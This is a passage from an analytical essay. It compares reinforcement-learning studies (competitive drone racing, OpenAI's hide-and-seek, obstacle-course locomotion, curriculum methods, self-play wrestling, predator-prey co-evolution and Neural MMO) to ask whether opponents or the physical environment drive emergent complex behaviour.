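A better test would change the reward and the opponent one at a time. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, December 2025, revised March 2026) is the closest later comparison. It does this with small four-rotor racing drones trained to fly through a series of gates.

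Most earlier work on learned drone racing trains one drone at a time and rewards it for progress. At each timestep, the drone earns

d(t − 1) − d(t),

where d is its distance to the center of the next gate. A drone that gets 10 centimeters closer earns 0.1, and one that drifts 10 centimeters away loses 0.1. Engineers call such a reward dense, because nearly every timestep brings some feedback.

Pasumarti and colleagues replaced it with a sparse reward tied to the race. A drone gets 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap in the lead. It loses points for violent turning and for crashing, but gets none for speed or for staying near the ideal line. They describe this as rewarding agents only for finishing a lap first, which is slightly too strong, since a drone in last place still earns points at every gate.

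They trained drones in the same simulator with each of the two kinds of reward, both alone and against a rival that was learning at the same time. They used two tracks, a figure-of-eight called the lemniscate and a harder one called the complex track, each with and without obstacles. The obstacles forced a drone to move away from the next gate before it could reach it. The drones had no information about where the obstacles were and had to learn this from their own position and their crashes.

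The table gives the share of 50 simulated runs in which a drone trained alone completed three laps, also flying alone.

| Track | Trained alone for progress | Trained alone with the race reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lemniscate, no obstacles | 100% | 100% |
| Lemniscate with obstacles | 0% | 98% |
| Complex, no obstacles | 98% | 94% |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

On clear tracks, the progress reward worked better. Both kinds of drone nearly always finished, but the ones trained for progress were faster, averaging 4.76 seconds per lap against 5.29 on the lemniscate track and 5.68 against 6.42 on the complex track.

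On the lemniscate with obstacles, changing the reward raised the success rate from 0 to 98 percent without a rival. If Pasumarti and colleagues had compared only the usual method, which trains a lone drone for progress, with their own, which trains a pair of drones to win, they would have credited the rival with that improvement. OpenAI's comparison also confounds the effect of opponents with the effect of the reward.

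The progress reward probably fails here because the losses come before the gains. Suppose a drone 3 meters from a gate has to back off to 4 meters to get around an obstacle. It loses 1 point as it backs away and gains 4 as it approaches the gate, for a total of 3, the same as it would get on a straight line. The detour therefore carries almost no penalty in the end, but a drone that has not yet found the way around receives only the loss.

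### What the rival added

Neither kind of lone drone succeeded on the complex track with obstacles. The one with the race reward completed a few single laps but never three in a row. When Pasumarti and colleagues trained drones with the same race reward against a rival, the resulting policy succeeded on the tracks with obstacles. It won an average of 91.17 percent of its simulated races across all tracks and opponents. On the tracks without obstacles, where lone drones trained for progress did best, it beat them in all 50 races on the lemniscate and 42 of 50 on the complex track.

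The margin was smaller where the task was easy. On the clear lemniscate track, it beat the lone drone with the race reward in only 62 percent of races. The paper attributes the shortfall largely to opponents that flew erratically or crashed into it.

Training against a rival did not help drones rewarded for progress. These drones, which also got a bonus for overtaking, often lost more races than those trained alone for progress, and they still could not deal with the obstacles. The authors suspect that the two dense rewards were hard to balance. A rival helped with the other kind of reward, most of all on the hardest course, but was useless or slightly harmful with this one. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, so a single figure for "the effect of competition" would hide these differences.

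Removing the rival probably also weakens the reward for speed. Pasumarti and colleagues write that the lone drone with the race reward "differs only in the number of agents" from theirs, which is true of the formula. But a drone with no rival is presumably always in the lead, so it would collect 10 points at every gate however slowly it got there, and only the time limit and the discounting of future reward would give it a reason to hurry. Against a rival, half of those points depend on being faster than an opponent that is also getting faster, so earning them takes more speed as training goes on.

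An autocurriculum consists of a standard that rises with the opponent's skill, so this is hardly a mistake in the experiment. But it does mean that the task changes even when the reward formula stays the same. The study didn't test a lone drone with a steadily shorter required lap time, which would also face a rising standard.

The drones trained with a rival and those trained alone also differed in smaller ways. After training each pair, the researchers kept the drone that had earned more reward, a selection step that lone drones didn't go through. Among the drones rewarded for progress, those with a rival also had an overtaking bonus. Most of the evidence for the winning policy comes from races, where a drone that has practiced against a rival has an advantage that may have little to do with flying skill.

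The paper's explanation for the success on the obstacle courses is that competition broadens the range of behaviors the drones discover during training. That would fit hide-and-seek, where seekers tried new things once the old ones stopped working. But the study did not measure how varied the drones' behavior was during training, so this explanation is a reasonable guess.

The finished policy's behavior shows the rival's influence more directly. While a rival was still in the race, the drone flew the complex track at an average of 5.9 meters per second, with a maximum of 9.9. After the rival crashed, the drone slowed to an average of 5.3 and a maximum of 8.7 on the same track, and it took the final gate at 5.4 meters per second instead of 8.3. It would now get the leader's points anyway, so flying fast only added risk. The drones also learned to block. In one real race, the leader swung wide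 on its way into a gate and forced the drone behind it into the frame. A drone training alone could not learn this, because blocking has no use without a rival.

### From the simulator to real drones

Pasumarti and colleagues then flew the policies on real 32-gram drones without further training. On the lemniscate, the average speed of the drone trained alone for progress differed by 0.76 meters per second between simulation and reality. For the drone trained with the race reward and a rival, the difference was 0.43 meters per second. This second drone also crashed less and was the only one to complete the real lemniscate with obstacles. The two drones raced each other three times on the complex track. The race-trained drone won two of the races, and the third ended in a collision.

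These results are encouraging for the method, but the speed comparison has the same problem as before. The lone drone and the competitive drone had different rewards, so the better transfer to reality could come from the rival, the reward or both. There were also only three races for each pairing.

On the real lemniscate, the drone trained for progress with a rival flew poorly and lost to every opponent except the winning policy. All three of their races were draws because the winning policy crashed too, twice while it had a clear lead. It had learned to race against a competent partner, and this rival's poor flying disrupted its racing. As a result, the winning policy's average win rate on that track was no better than that of the drone trained alone for progress, even though it beat that drone in their direct races.

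### Lone racers in a crowd

The results look different again when more drones share the track. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind, compared several training methods in 64,000 simulated four-drone races. Some policies had trained alone and could not perceive other drones. Others had trained in "league play", where a learning drone races past versions of itself three quarters of the time and otherwise races policies from a fixed pool of 20, including some that trained alone.

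The lone policies had the fastest average lap, 4.93 seconds against 4.96 for league play, and took the largest share of first places. So practice against rivals did not make these drones faster, and the authors concede that ignoring opponents might be the better strategy under strict winner-takes-all scoring.

Policies trained alone often fail to finish. They had learned the physical course but nothing about the other racers on it, and they all fly nearly the same ideal line. When four copies of one policy raced each other, there was an 85 percent chance of a collision at the first gate. Most crashes in the four-drone races involved another drone, and few involved a gate or a wall. Averaged over races with one to eight drones, policies trained alone crashed 77.99 percent of the time, compared with 23.30 percent for league-play policies.

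Training with other drones was not enough to prepare a policy for unfamiliar opponents either. Geles and colleagues also trained four drones together from the start, each with its own policy. These groups avoided collisions almost perfectly, because each member settled on a different line through the gates. But when copies of one member raced each other, they completed only about 60 percent of the course. Each member's policy had adapted to its three training partners, much as a self-play policy can adapt to one particular opponent.

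The study gives less evidence about where the flying skill came from, but what it gives suggests the course was the source. The main reward term, progress toward the next gate, had a weight of 1.0, while race position had a weight of 0.01. Early in league-play training, opponents were invisible and the learning drone could pass straight through them, so that it could first learn to fly the course quickly. The gates also started at twice their normal size and shrank during training. The basic skill and its curriculum therefore came from the physical task and the designers, and the opponents came in later to teach something else.

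Even the lower crash rate is not due to opponents alone. The drones in league play lost points for flying too close to one another and for colliding, so here too, adding other drones changed the reward. Changing the weight of that penalty made the drones either faster and riskier or slower and safer.

Racers can also affect each other through physics. The air that a drone's rotors push down disturbs any drone beneath it, and Geles and colleagues included a rough model of this in the simulator. The disturbance is a gust of wind to the lower drone, but its location depends on where a competitor chooses to fly, so it is both an ecological and a social pressure.

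### Obstacles without opponents

*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) shows that a lone agent with a simple physical goal can learn complex behavior without opponents. Heess and colleagues trained three simulated bodies to travel along obstacle courses: a two-legged walker that could move only in a vertical plane, a four-legged walker, and a humanoid with 21 powered joints.

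The reward was mainly for forward speed, with small adjustments for effort, posture or staying near the middle of the track. It varied slightly from body to body, but for any one body the researchers did not change it to bring out particular behaviors. The computer generated a new course for every episode, with hurdles, gaps, hovering platforms, walls to weave between, or uneven ground.

The walker learned to jump over gaps, clear hurdles nearly as tall as its body, and crouch to get under platforms. The four-legged body learned to turn left and right around walls, although it earned reward only for going forward. It also learned to distinguish obstacles it could climb from those it had to go around. As with box use in hide-and-seek, no one rewarded these skills directly, but the obstacles made them useful.

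A physical world can also supply a curriculum. Heess and colleagues point out that a walker has to get over some obstacles by luck before training can reinforce anything, which rarely happens if all the hurdles are tall. The seekers faced the same bottleneck with their ramps. Heess and colleagues compared courses that mixed high and low hurdles at random with courses whose hurdles gradually got higher. The walker improved faster on the graduated courses, whether it was tested on easy or hard hurdles.

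Another of their comparisons isolates the effect of the physical world better than OpenAI's comparison isolates the effect of opponents. They trained some walkers and four-legged bodies to move forward on flat ground and others to move forward over hurdles, then tested them in conditions new to both groups, such as altered friction, rubble, slopes, and stronger or weaker muscles. Those trained on hurdles did notably better in some of the tests. However, the tests measured how well a gait held up, not how many strategies the agent had. The results also come from representative policies, so they don't show how much the advantage varies between training runs.

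The walkers had a much easier problem than the drones, which also earned reward for progress but could not get past obstacles at all. The walkers received measurements of the terrain ahead, whereas the drones had to discover obstacles by hitting them. The walkers could also jump or duck most obstacles while still moving forward, and even the slalom walls called mainly for sideways movement. The drones had to go backward first. Whether a lone learner makes progress therefore depends heavily on how the physical task is laid out, and the drones' failures do not show that learning without rivals fails in general.

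The humanoid was less reliable. Its results varied a good deal between training runs and depended on details such as when an episode ended. Some runs got stuck in odd gaits, though the authors obtained several good runners for every terrain. They explicitly do not claim that varied environments will be enough to produce complex behavior.

Even so, an agent clearly doesn't need an opponent to learn complex skills that nobody rewarded directly. The skills in this study differ from those in hide-and-seek. They require a lot of coordination, since the humanoid has to control many joints at once while OpenAI's agents could just slide around, but they don't involve moving objects into place for later use. They also correspond closely to the obstacles the designers chose: gaps led to jumping, platforms to crouching, and walls to turning. The obstacles don't get harder in response to the walker's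 progress, so once it can handle everything in the designers' range, further training will make it faster and steadier, but a new skill will usually require someone to add a new kind of obstacle.

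## What happens when the competition stays and the physical world changes?

To find out how much the six phases depended on randomization, Baker and colleagues kept the hiders and seekers but took away parts of their arena. They kept the training method and the reward the same, made the training games less varied step by step, and recorded how many phases still appeared. The table gives the results for three settings.

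| Interior walls | Team sizes | Phases that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Generated at random for each game | 1 to 3 hiders, 1 to 3 seekers | 6 |
| None | Varying from game to game | 4 |
| None | Always 1 hider and 1 seeker | 2 |

In the poorer arenas, hiders sometimes used cruder ways of staying out of sight. They ran away and used boxes as movable shields, holding a box between themselves and the seeker as both moved. Hiders in the early builds without a boundary had done much the same with a wall, according to *AI Finds A Way*.

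These hiders had as much reason to hide as those in the full arena, and their seekers were learning too, but building a shelter took more work. One box can close a room with a single doorway, while a fort on an open floor needs at least three straight boxes, because it takes at least three straight sides to enclose a space. A lone hider has 96 timesteps to prepare, so it can spend all of them on the doorway or 32 on each side of a triangle. Two sides of a triangle also give little protection, because a seeker can go around to the open third side.

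The drop from six phases to four is good evidence that competition alone doesn't determine how far the sequence goes. It is less clear which property of the walls matters, because they give the hiders something to build against and also make every game different. Removing them removes both, so we can't tell from these settings whether one fixed set of walls would have been enough.

The drop from four phases to two, by contrast, came with a change in the teams, while the arena stayed free of walls. A shield works well in a duel, where the hider has only one line of sight to block. Two seekers can approach from different sides, and a team of hiders scores badly if a seeker sees any one of them. Larger teams probably made the shield fail more often and so gave the hiders a reason to build. If so, the last row of the table is better evidence about social pressure than about the physical world.

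Tool use can still appear when one agent plays against another. In *AgentGarten*'s version of this game, agents made shelters and used ramps in an arena with an inner wall and an entrance to block, although they had the advantage of general knowledge.

### Why a broader task was easier to learn

Variety helped even though an agent that meets new walls, objects and teammates in every game has more to learn, and might progress more slowly, than one that always plays in the same empty square. The agents' main difficulty is discovering useful behavior. Dragging a ramp is easy for a seeker that already knows why it should. Kanitscheider and Edwards describe wide randomization as a way around this problem. The designer trains agents in many arenas in the hope that a small fraction of the arenas will lead to a new skill.

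A small fraction of favorable layouts can be enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the ramp starts against the right wall in one game in a thousand, and a seeker moving at random gets over the wall in one in a hundred of those games and one in a million of the others. A million games will then contain about eleven crossings, ten of them from the thousand games with the favorable layout. If the ramp always started far away, there would be about one.

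Always starting the ramp against the wall would not work either, because the seeker would learn to climb the ramp but never to fetch it. Random layouts include some with the ramp against the wall and some with it a meter away. A seeker that has learned to climb in the first kind only has to add a short pull in the second, so it can progress from easy layouts to slightly harder ones without anyone putting them in order.

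*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* works out an exact example. Two players play up to n rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The first player gets a point only by winning every round, and any loss or draw ends the game with nothing for either side. If both play at random, the chance of a point is

(1/3)ⁿ,

which for ten rounds is 1 in 59,049. The number of games needed to learn the value of the opening position therefore grows exponentially with n. Now let some games start at the last round, where the first player wins one time in three. A few games are enough to learn what that round is worth. Training can then start one round earlier and treat the value of the last round as the prize, and so on back to the beginning. The number of games needed now grows only in proportion to n.

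Ramp use has a similar structure, since the seeker is rewarded only for completing the whole sequence. The paper applied the idea to the reduced arena with one room, one box and one ramp. Its method stores situations from earlier games and starts new games from those where the critic's predictions are changing quickly or where the two sides' critics disagree. About 30 percent of the games still start in the ordinary way. Most of the chosen starts had the hiders already inside the room while they were learning to build forts, and the seeker close to the walls while it was learning to use the ramp. All four phases possible in that arena appeared, with half as many samples as ordinary self-play needed. The agents still had to learn against each other, so the gain came from the choice of starting situations.

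*Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) goes further and stops the opponent from adapting. A single seeker has to use a ramp to get into the room, where the hider never moves. When the starting positions were uniformly random, the seeker succeeded in 15.3 percent of tests after 25 million timesteps, and results varied widely across the three training runs. When training began with easy starting positions and expanded outward from those the seeker had just mastered, the seeker succeeded in 99.7 percent. Another method that works backward from the goal reached 76.7 percent.

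So a seeker can learn to use a ramp without a hider that responds to it, which weakens the claim that competition is necessary for that skill. However, the researchers had to decide in advance that ramp use was worth teaching and provide a target that a seeker could reach only by climbing. In the full game, the hiders created the same problem when they learned to close their doors.

Choosing the arenas badly can lose most of the benefit. The successful teacher, which placed the boxes and the ramp, was one of several that Kanitscheider and Edwards tried. Another was rewarded when the agents' choice of next action differed from that of a second network trained to imitate them. With that teacher, 60 percent of runs reached ramp use, no more than with random placement, and 36 percent reached ramp defense, compared with 25 percent with random placement. With a third teacher, rewarded for arrangements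 in which the critic's prediction was wrong, every run reached ramp defense.

When they let a teacher choose the agents' starting positions as well as the objects', the results were much worse. They suspect that random starting positions had kept the teacher from concentrating on too narrow a set of arenas.

Their other test shows where randomization stops helping. A lone agent has to reach a box in a maze of 20 rooms without doors, so it can change rooms only by climbing a ramp and balancing along the tops of the walls. In about 7 percent of random layouts, the agent starts in the same room as the box and has to move to it. In another 7 percent, it starts in the room with the ramp and has to climb. The remaining 86 percent are impossible. Agents trained on random layouts did clearly worse in the hard mazes than agents whose teacher looked for disagreement between critics. When a coin flip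 also decided whether each game gave double the reward or none, agents trained on random layouts learned none of the hard mazes.

A wide range of worlds therefore helps only if the learner can learn something from enough of them. Hide-and-seek may have met this condition by luck, since almost any arrangement of boxes lets a hider block a seeker's view for a while.

### Changing the boxes and the locks

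Some much smaller changes to the arena also had a large effect. Baker and colleagues report that the agents needed far more games when there were fewer long boxes, and also when each agent had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team. Neither change affects the scoring or the opponents' goals.

Long boxes, like walls, reduce how much the hiders have to get right by accident before they learn that building a barrier helps. One long box can cover a doorway or form one side of a fort in the open, while several short boxes have to stand exactly side by side to do the same job.

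The effect of the locks is harder to explain. A hider can unlock and move a box that a teammate locked in the wrong place if the locks are shared by the team, but presumably not if they are individual, so with individual locks one hider's mistake could spoil the fort for everybody. Such mistakes would be common early in training, when the agents lock things more or less at random. Baker and colleagues don't isolate the mechanism, but the result shows that a rule about who can unlock an object can slow the whole sequence down.

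In a further variant, which Baker and colleagues call the quadrant environment, changing the physical world changes the hiders' strategy. The arena has a single room in one corner, and the agents cannot lock ramps, so the hiders can't use the ramp defense from the full game. Instead, they pull the ramp into the room and then close the doorways with boxes.

Seekers have learned to climb in in both arenas, so they put the same pressure on the hiders. Only the rule about locking ramps has removed the hiders' old defense. In Kanitscheider and Edwards's version of the quadrant, an agent loses 10 points for taking an object outside the arena, so hiders can't copy the trick of shoving a ramp out through the outer wall without losing points. This rule change is direct evidence that the arena shapes what a new strategy will be.

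Removing the hiders' ability to lock ramps may even have left them better off. Seekers need a ramp to get onto a box and surf it, and they can't use one that is shut inside the hiders' room. Shutting the ramp inside, the hiders' second-best option, therefore blocks the strategy that beat their best option, locking it. A designer comparing the two rules on paper could easily have predicted that removing the lock would leave the hiders worse off.

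### Adding food

Baker and colleagues also added food to hide-and-seek, so hiders could earn reward from it as well as from staying hidden. Food is the resource that ecological theories of intelligence usually start from, though these agents still can't starve. Adding it made a particular part of the arena matter to the hiders' reward.

In one version, the food stayed in a fixed place, so a fort had to protect only that spot. In another, it could appear anywhere within a region of the play area. When the region was one sixth or one fifth as wide as the play area, the hiders built a larger fort that covered the whole region. When it was one quarter as wide, they ignored the food and just hid.

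If the region is a square, these sizes are about 2.8, 4 and 6.3 percent of the floor. The barrier around the largest region has to be 1.5 times as long as the barrier around the smallest. The food was still there and worth having, but the hiders had limited boxes and limited time to place them. A bigger fort also has more places where a gap can form, and the whole team loses points for as long as a seeker can see in through one.

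The hiders need a large fort for the food and a safe one against the seekers. They can have both up to a certain size, beyond which safety takes priority. A richer reward in the physical world therefore led to more ambitious building only while the hiders could defend what they built. If the seekers had been harmless, the hiders could have collected the food without building anything.

Food added little here if we count successive strategies. The hiders had to move boxes into a wider arrangement, but a bigger fort isn't a new kind of strategy.

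In the food-protection game, the hiders must keep the seekers away from the food. They learned to trap the seekers in a corner. They used the same boxes as in the usual fort, but enclosed their opponents instead of themselves. A seeker that can't leave its corner can't reach food anywhere in the arena, so one barrier protects all of it.

Tool use appeared in these variants too, and Baker and colleagues take this as further evidence that interaction between agents is a promising route to new skills. The variants show that the result doesn't depend on one exact set of rules, but they can't separate the opponents' contribution from the arena's, because every variant had both competing agents and movable boxes. The differences between the variants are more informative, because agents used boxes as a door, a wide enclosure or a cage depending on what there was to protect and where.

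### When opponents and objects are not enough

Even with opponents and a rich arena, agents that learn too poorly can fail to get anywhere near box surfing. Baker and colleagues tested this by changing the batch size, the amount of experience used in each policy update, which they counted in stretches of ten consecutive timesteps from one agent. Training reached ramp defense with batches of 32,000 stretches or more, but never converged with batches of 16,000 or 8,000.

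A game with four agents produces 960 timesteps of individual experience, so a batch of 8,000 stretches contains about 83 games' worth of experience, and a batch of 32,000 contains about 333. If a seeker got into a fort by accident once in 200 games, about two thirds of the small batches would contain no such accident, compared with about a fifth of the large ones. The total number of accidents over millions of games is the same either way, but with small batches the policy goes through more updates between accidents, and each update is noisier. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so a batch a quarter of the size has twice the error. The policy may well drift away from a new trick before learning to use it reliably.

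"Never converged" is a little too strong, however. OpenAI says in its announcement that the small batches did not reach ramp defense "in the allotted number of episodes", so they might have reached it with more training. Increasing the batch size beyond 32,000 cut the training time drastically but barely changed how many games the agents needed.

That number was high in any case. The 132.3 million games before ramp defense were played in 34 hours, or roughly 1,080 per second. *SRL* later repeated the experiment after trying several existing training systems, none of which could handle batches of this size and reproduce the result.

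More computing power can partly make up for a harder world. In the *SRL* experiments, the researchers doubled the size of the playground and also doubled the scale of the training there. Doubling the training scale halved the training time in one of their two hardware setups, which used more than 15,000 processor cores, but made almost no difference in the other. The larger playground thus made the strategy harder to learn, but not impossible.

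What the critic could see mattered as much as the batch size. When Baker and colleagues restricted it from the whole arena to only what the agents could observe, the agents did not progress beyond using ramps.

It is plausible that ramp defense in particular would fail. The encouragement to move a ramp away during preparation has to come from the critic. Once the hider is back behind its wall, it can no longer see the ramp. A critic with only the hider's view has to infer from memory that the seekers can't use the ramp, and if it fails to, it will rate the position no safer than before. The seekers and ramps were unchanged, but the agents had lost a reliable signal that moving the ramps helped.

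A phase can be missing from a poorer arena because the arena makes it impossible, because the opponents never make it worthwhile, or because the agents haven't found it yet. Even in the full arena, box surfing took about 270 million more games to appear after ramp defense. If agents in an arena without walls stop at four phases, that shows the walls sped up the later discoveries, but it doesn't prove that those discoveries are impossible without them.

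### The world as a ceiling

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the space of strategies in hide-and-seek is inherently bounded, and they don't expect agents to go beyond the six phases in the current game. Surf defense shows why. Once the hiders have closed their fort and locked every box and ramp, the seekers have nothing left to move and can only run around the arena looking for a gap. Any further progress would mainly be hiders locking things faster and seekers getting better at exploiting games in which the hiders don't finish.

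The limit is even clearer in the reduced arena. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* describes it as a game with a known Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Its agents reach this equilibrium with ramp defense. The arena has one ramp and one box, which the hiders need to block the doorway. Once they have locked the box there and put the ramp out of use, the seekers can't surf because they have no ramp to climb and no box to ride.

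At that point the seeker is losing and has a strong incentive to change, but more training won't produce a fifth phase because the arena allows no counter-strategy that the seeker hasn't already used. For new strategies to appear, someone has to add objects, change the rules or enlarge the world. Baker and colleagues point out that their simulator makes such extensions easy.

However, it is hard to tell when agents have run out of new strategies. The researchers had already wrongly concluded this once, after ramp defense. In an arena with one box and one ramp, a researcher could check nearly everything a seeker might try. With up to nine boxes, two ramps and a physics engine that sometimes lets solid objects pass through walls, six phases is the researchers' best estimate of the limit.

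## Do other physical worlds with many agents show the same pattern?

In hide-and-seek, the opponents mostly determined when a new strategy became worthwhile, and the arena mostly determined what that strategy could be. Six other simulated worlds, from a bare wrestling ring to an ocean with 60,000 inhabitants, broadly fit this pattern, which suggests it isn't specific to one game with boxes and ramps. But competition sometimes produces very little, and in one case the training method determined whether complexity grew at all, even with the same arena and the same kinds of opponent.

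### Fights in a nearly empty ring

Two years before hide-and-seek, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, most of them OpenAI researchers, made the boldest claim for competition. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), they argue that agents trained by self-play can develop behavior "far more complex than the environment itself". Their example is Go, which has simple rules but very difficult strategies.

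"Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition" describes four one-on-one games in MuJoCo, the simulator later used for hide-and-seek. In Run to Goal, two agents face each other and each tries to reach the opposite side first. In You Shall Not Pass, one agent tries to cross and the other tries to stop it without falling over. In Sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of a round ring. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. A win is usually worth 1,000 points and a loss −1,000. The agents have no objects to use except the ball and goal in Kick and Defend.

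The agents learned a lot in these bare arenas. A blocker raised its hand to stop a runner, and the runner eventually learned to duck. One wrestler learned to charge, while its opponent stepped aside at the edge of the ring. A kicker moved quickly left and right in front of the ball to fool the goalkeeper.

Bansal and colleagues identified these behaviors by watching the agents. They had no measure of complexity for either the behavior or the environment, so "far more complex" is a judgment. It also depends on whether the environment includes the agents' bodies, which are complex even though the arenas are simple. Some agents are four-legged "ants" with 8 powered joints, and others are humanoids with 17. The simulator allows a humanoid to raise an arm, duck under one, butt with its head or lose its balance. The ball-shaped agents in hide-and-seek could do none of these things.

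In Run to Goal, the ants learned to block each other and use their legs to topple the opponent, while the humanoids mostly avoided each other and ran for the goal as fast as they could. The rules and the reward were the same for both, so the difference most likely comes from their bodies.

The ducking runner also resembles the lone walkers of Heess and colleagues, which learned to crouch under hovering platforms. An opponent's arm and a fixed platform can evidently lead to much the same movement. But a designer chose the platform's height, while the blocker raised its hand because doing so stopped runners, so competition produced an obstacle that nobody had to design.

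### Learning to stand before learning to fight

Competition did not get these agents started. A humanoid that moves at random falls over, so it almost never wins, and training has nothing to reinforce. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a reward for basic movement, such as standing up and moving forward, which faded out as training went on:

reward = α × movement reward + (1 − α) × result of the game.

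The result counts only at the last timestep. The weight α shrinks steadily to 0, usually over the first 10 to 15 percent of training. The researchers found this early help crucial.

They also tested whether the movement reward, rather than the contest, had taught the agents to fight. A second group, which kept the movement reward throughout training alongside the reward for winning, lost to the first by a clear margin. Its wrestlers only learned to stand and move toward the center of the ring. Its goalkeepers learned to stay upright but not to defend, and its kickers carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it. So the designers' reward taught the basic skills but hindered the agents if it continued. The racing drones in league play similarly learned to fly the course first and to race against rivals later.

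The goalkeepers also got two lasting bonuses, 500 points for a successful defense in which they touched the ball and another 500 if they were still standing at the end. Bansal and colleagues kept these bonuses because the resulting defense looked more realistic.

Randomization, which helped so much in hide-and-seek, could prevent learning here. The kickers never learned to kick when the ball and the players started in widely varying positions, and if the positions never varied, they learned to kick only from that one spot. The researchers solved this by starting with a little variation and increasing it. Unlike a badly placed box, a clumsy kick from a random position probably hardly ever earns a reward.

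One test seems to favor competition over solitary training. The researchers subjected a humanoid trained to sumo wrestle and another trained alone to walk to simulated gusts of wind, in trials of up to 500 timesteps. In the weakest wind, the wrestler lasted 372 timesteps on average and the walker 179. In the strongest, they lasted 123 and 95. However, the wrestler had trained to hold its ground, with an early movement reward for standing near the center of the ring, while the walker had trained to go forward. A fairer comparison would use a lone humanoid trained to stay upright while the simulator pushed it at random.

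Researchers have since applied competitive training to two-legged soccer, robotic manipulation and drone volleyball, according to *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026).

### When opponents lead each other in circles

Bansal and colleagues also found that when agents trained only against the newest version of their opponent, one side took an early lead and the other never caught up. Training against randomly chosen older versions worked better, but the best range of versions to choose from depended on the agent's body.

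In sumo, humanoids trained against only the newest opponents won 25 percent of their matches against the other groups. Those trained against opponents from the more recent half of training won 63 percent. Training against opponents from the whole history lowered this to 35 percent, probably because the earliest humanoids fall over unaided, so a wrestler learns nothing from them. For ants, using the whole history worked best, winning 50 percent of matches compared with 34 percent for training on the newest opponents, perhaps because a flailing ant is still a decent opponent in a small ring.

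*AgilePE* (2026), a paper on drones that chase each other, still lists cycling strategies, forgetting and the collapse of one side among the failures of plain self-play.

Simione and Nolfi (2019) give the most direct evidence that such failures can stop complexity from growing, in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*. They evolved simulated predator and prey robots, each 17 centimeters wide, in a walled arena 3 meters on a side. A predator did better the sooner it touched the prey, and the prey did better the longer it escaped. The robots did not learn during their lives. Each had a neural network described by 442 numbers, and its offspring inherited those numbers with 2 percent replaced at random. The offspring replaced its parent if it did at least as well.

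Unlike most work on this question, the study has a formula for behavioral complexity. It averages how much a robot changes its speed from one timestep to the next:

c = (1 / 2s) × Σ ( |vₜ − vₜ₋₁| + |wₜ − wₜ₋₁| ),

where v is the forward speed the robot's network calls for, w is the turning speed, and s is the number of timesteps. A robot that drives at a constant speed in a straight line or a circle scores 0. If it switches from a forward speed of 5 to a backward speed of 5 without changing how fast it turns, that timestep adds 10 to the sum.

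Simione and Nolfi compared the scores with recorded chases. Robots that drove steadily scored low, and the highest scores went to predators that suddenly reversed to block one escape attempt after another. But a robot that trembled on the spot would score higher still, because the formula measures restless movement, which happened to go with skill in this arena. They note that the formula wouldn't work well for bodies with jointed limbs or for much longer episodes.

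They compared three ways of evolving the robots, with five runs of 150,000 generations each:

- *Vanilla*: all 80 robots of one species compete against all 80 of the other.
- *Standard*: ten robots evolve for 100 generations against ten opponents, which the algorithm picks for being strong and different from one another. The new robots then face all 80 opponents, including the 70 they did not evolve against, and the algorithm discards those that do badly overall.
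- *Simplified*: the same as Standard, but the ten opponents are just the ones with the best average results.

Under Standard, the complexity of both species rose until about generation 90,000. Under Simplified, it rose until about generation 110,000 but ended lower than under Standard. Under Vanilla, it did not change significantly.

The Vanilla robots kept improving against their current opponents but made no lasting progress, because they cycled through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors. For example, predators that cut off prey dodging to the left will spread, even if they have become very bad at catching prey that dodge right. Simione and Nolfi call such changes opportunistic. The 70 opponents that Standard holds back limit these changes, because a predator that can catch only one kind of prey will do badly against the rest.

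As in hide-and-seek, scores against current opponents don't distinguish this cycle from real progress. Standard predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey of their own time, but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Their performance against the last generation's prey correlated strongly with their complexity, at 0.90, and the corresponding correlation for prey was 0.95. Under Vanilla there was no correlation. Even under Standard, some improvements made behavior simpler, but more of them made it more complex.

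All three methods used the same arena, the same bodies and two species that adapted to each other. An adapting opponent in a suitable world is therefore not enough for growth. The training method also has to keep what was useful against earlier or different opponents. In hide-and-seek, agents trained with small batches failed to reach ramp defense, which also suggests that the training method matters.

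Simione and Nolfi also added a post to the middle of the arena, 10 centimeters wide and tall enough for prey to hide behind. Progress continued at a similar rate under Standard and Simplified, and Vanilla still did poorly. This is only weak evidence that the physical world matters little, because one fixed post is a small addition and the predators, previously slower than the prey, were now equally fast. The comparison also covers only success in catching and escaping, not the complexity score.

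Later work suggests that the choice of method may affect how fast progress happens more than whether it happens. In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) compared four methods with predators and prey. All four led to long-term progress, but at very different rates.

### What a crowd adds to a map

In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) were more cautious about competition than Bansal and colleagues, although Igor Mordatch worked on both papers and on hide-and-seek. They call competition "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself", meaning that rivals can amplify a world's challenges but can't produce interesting behavior if the world doesn't support it.

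The world resembles a massively multiplayer online game. Agents live on a grid of tiles and lose one unit of food and one of water at every timestep. A forest tile gives 5 units of food and is then empty, with a 2.5 percent chance of growing back at each timestep. Agents can also attack each other and steal food and water. The only reward is 1 point for each timestep an agent stays alive.

Agents aren't rewarded for exploring, but exploring becomes useful when many others are eating the same limited food. An empty forest tile takes 40 timesteps on average to grow back, and its 5 units of food feed one agent for 5 timesteps, so an agent needs about 8 forest tiles to live on indefinitely. A lone agent can stay in one small wood next to a lake, but 128 agents need about 1,024 tiles between them, so many of them have to go farther.

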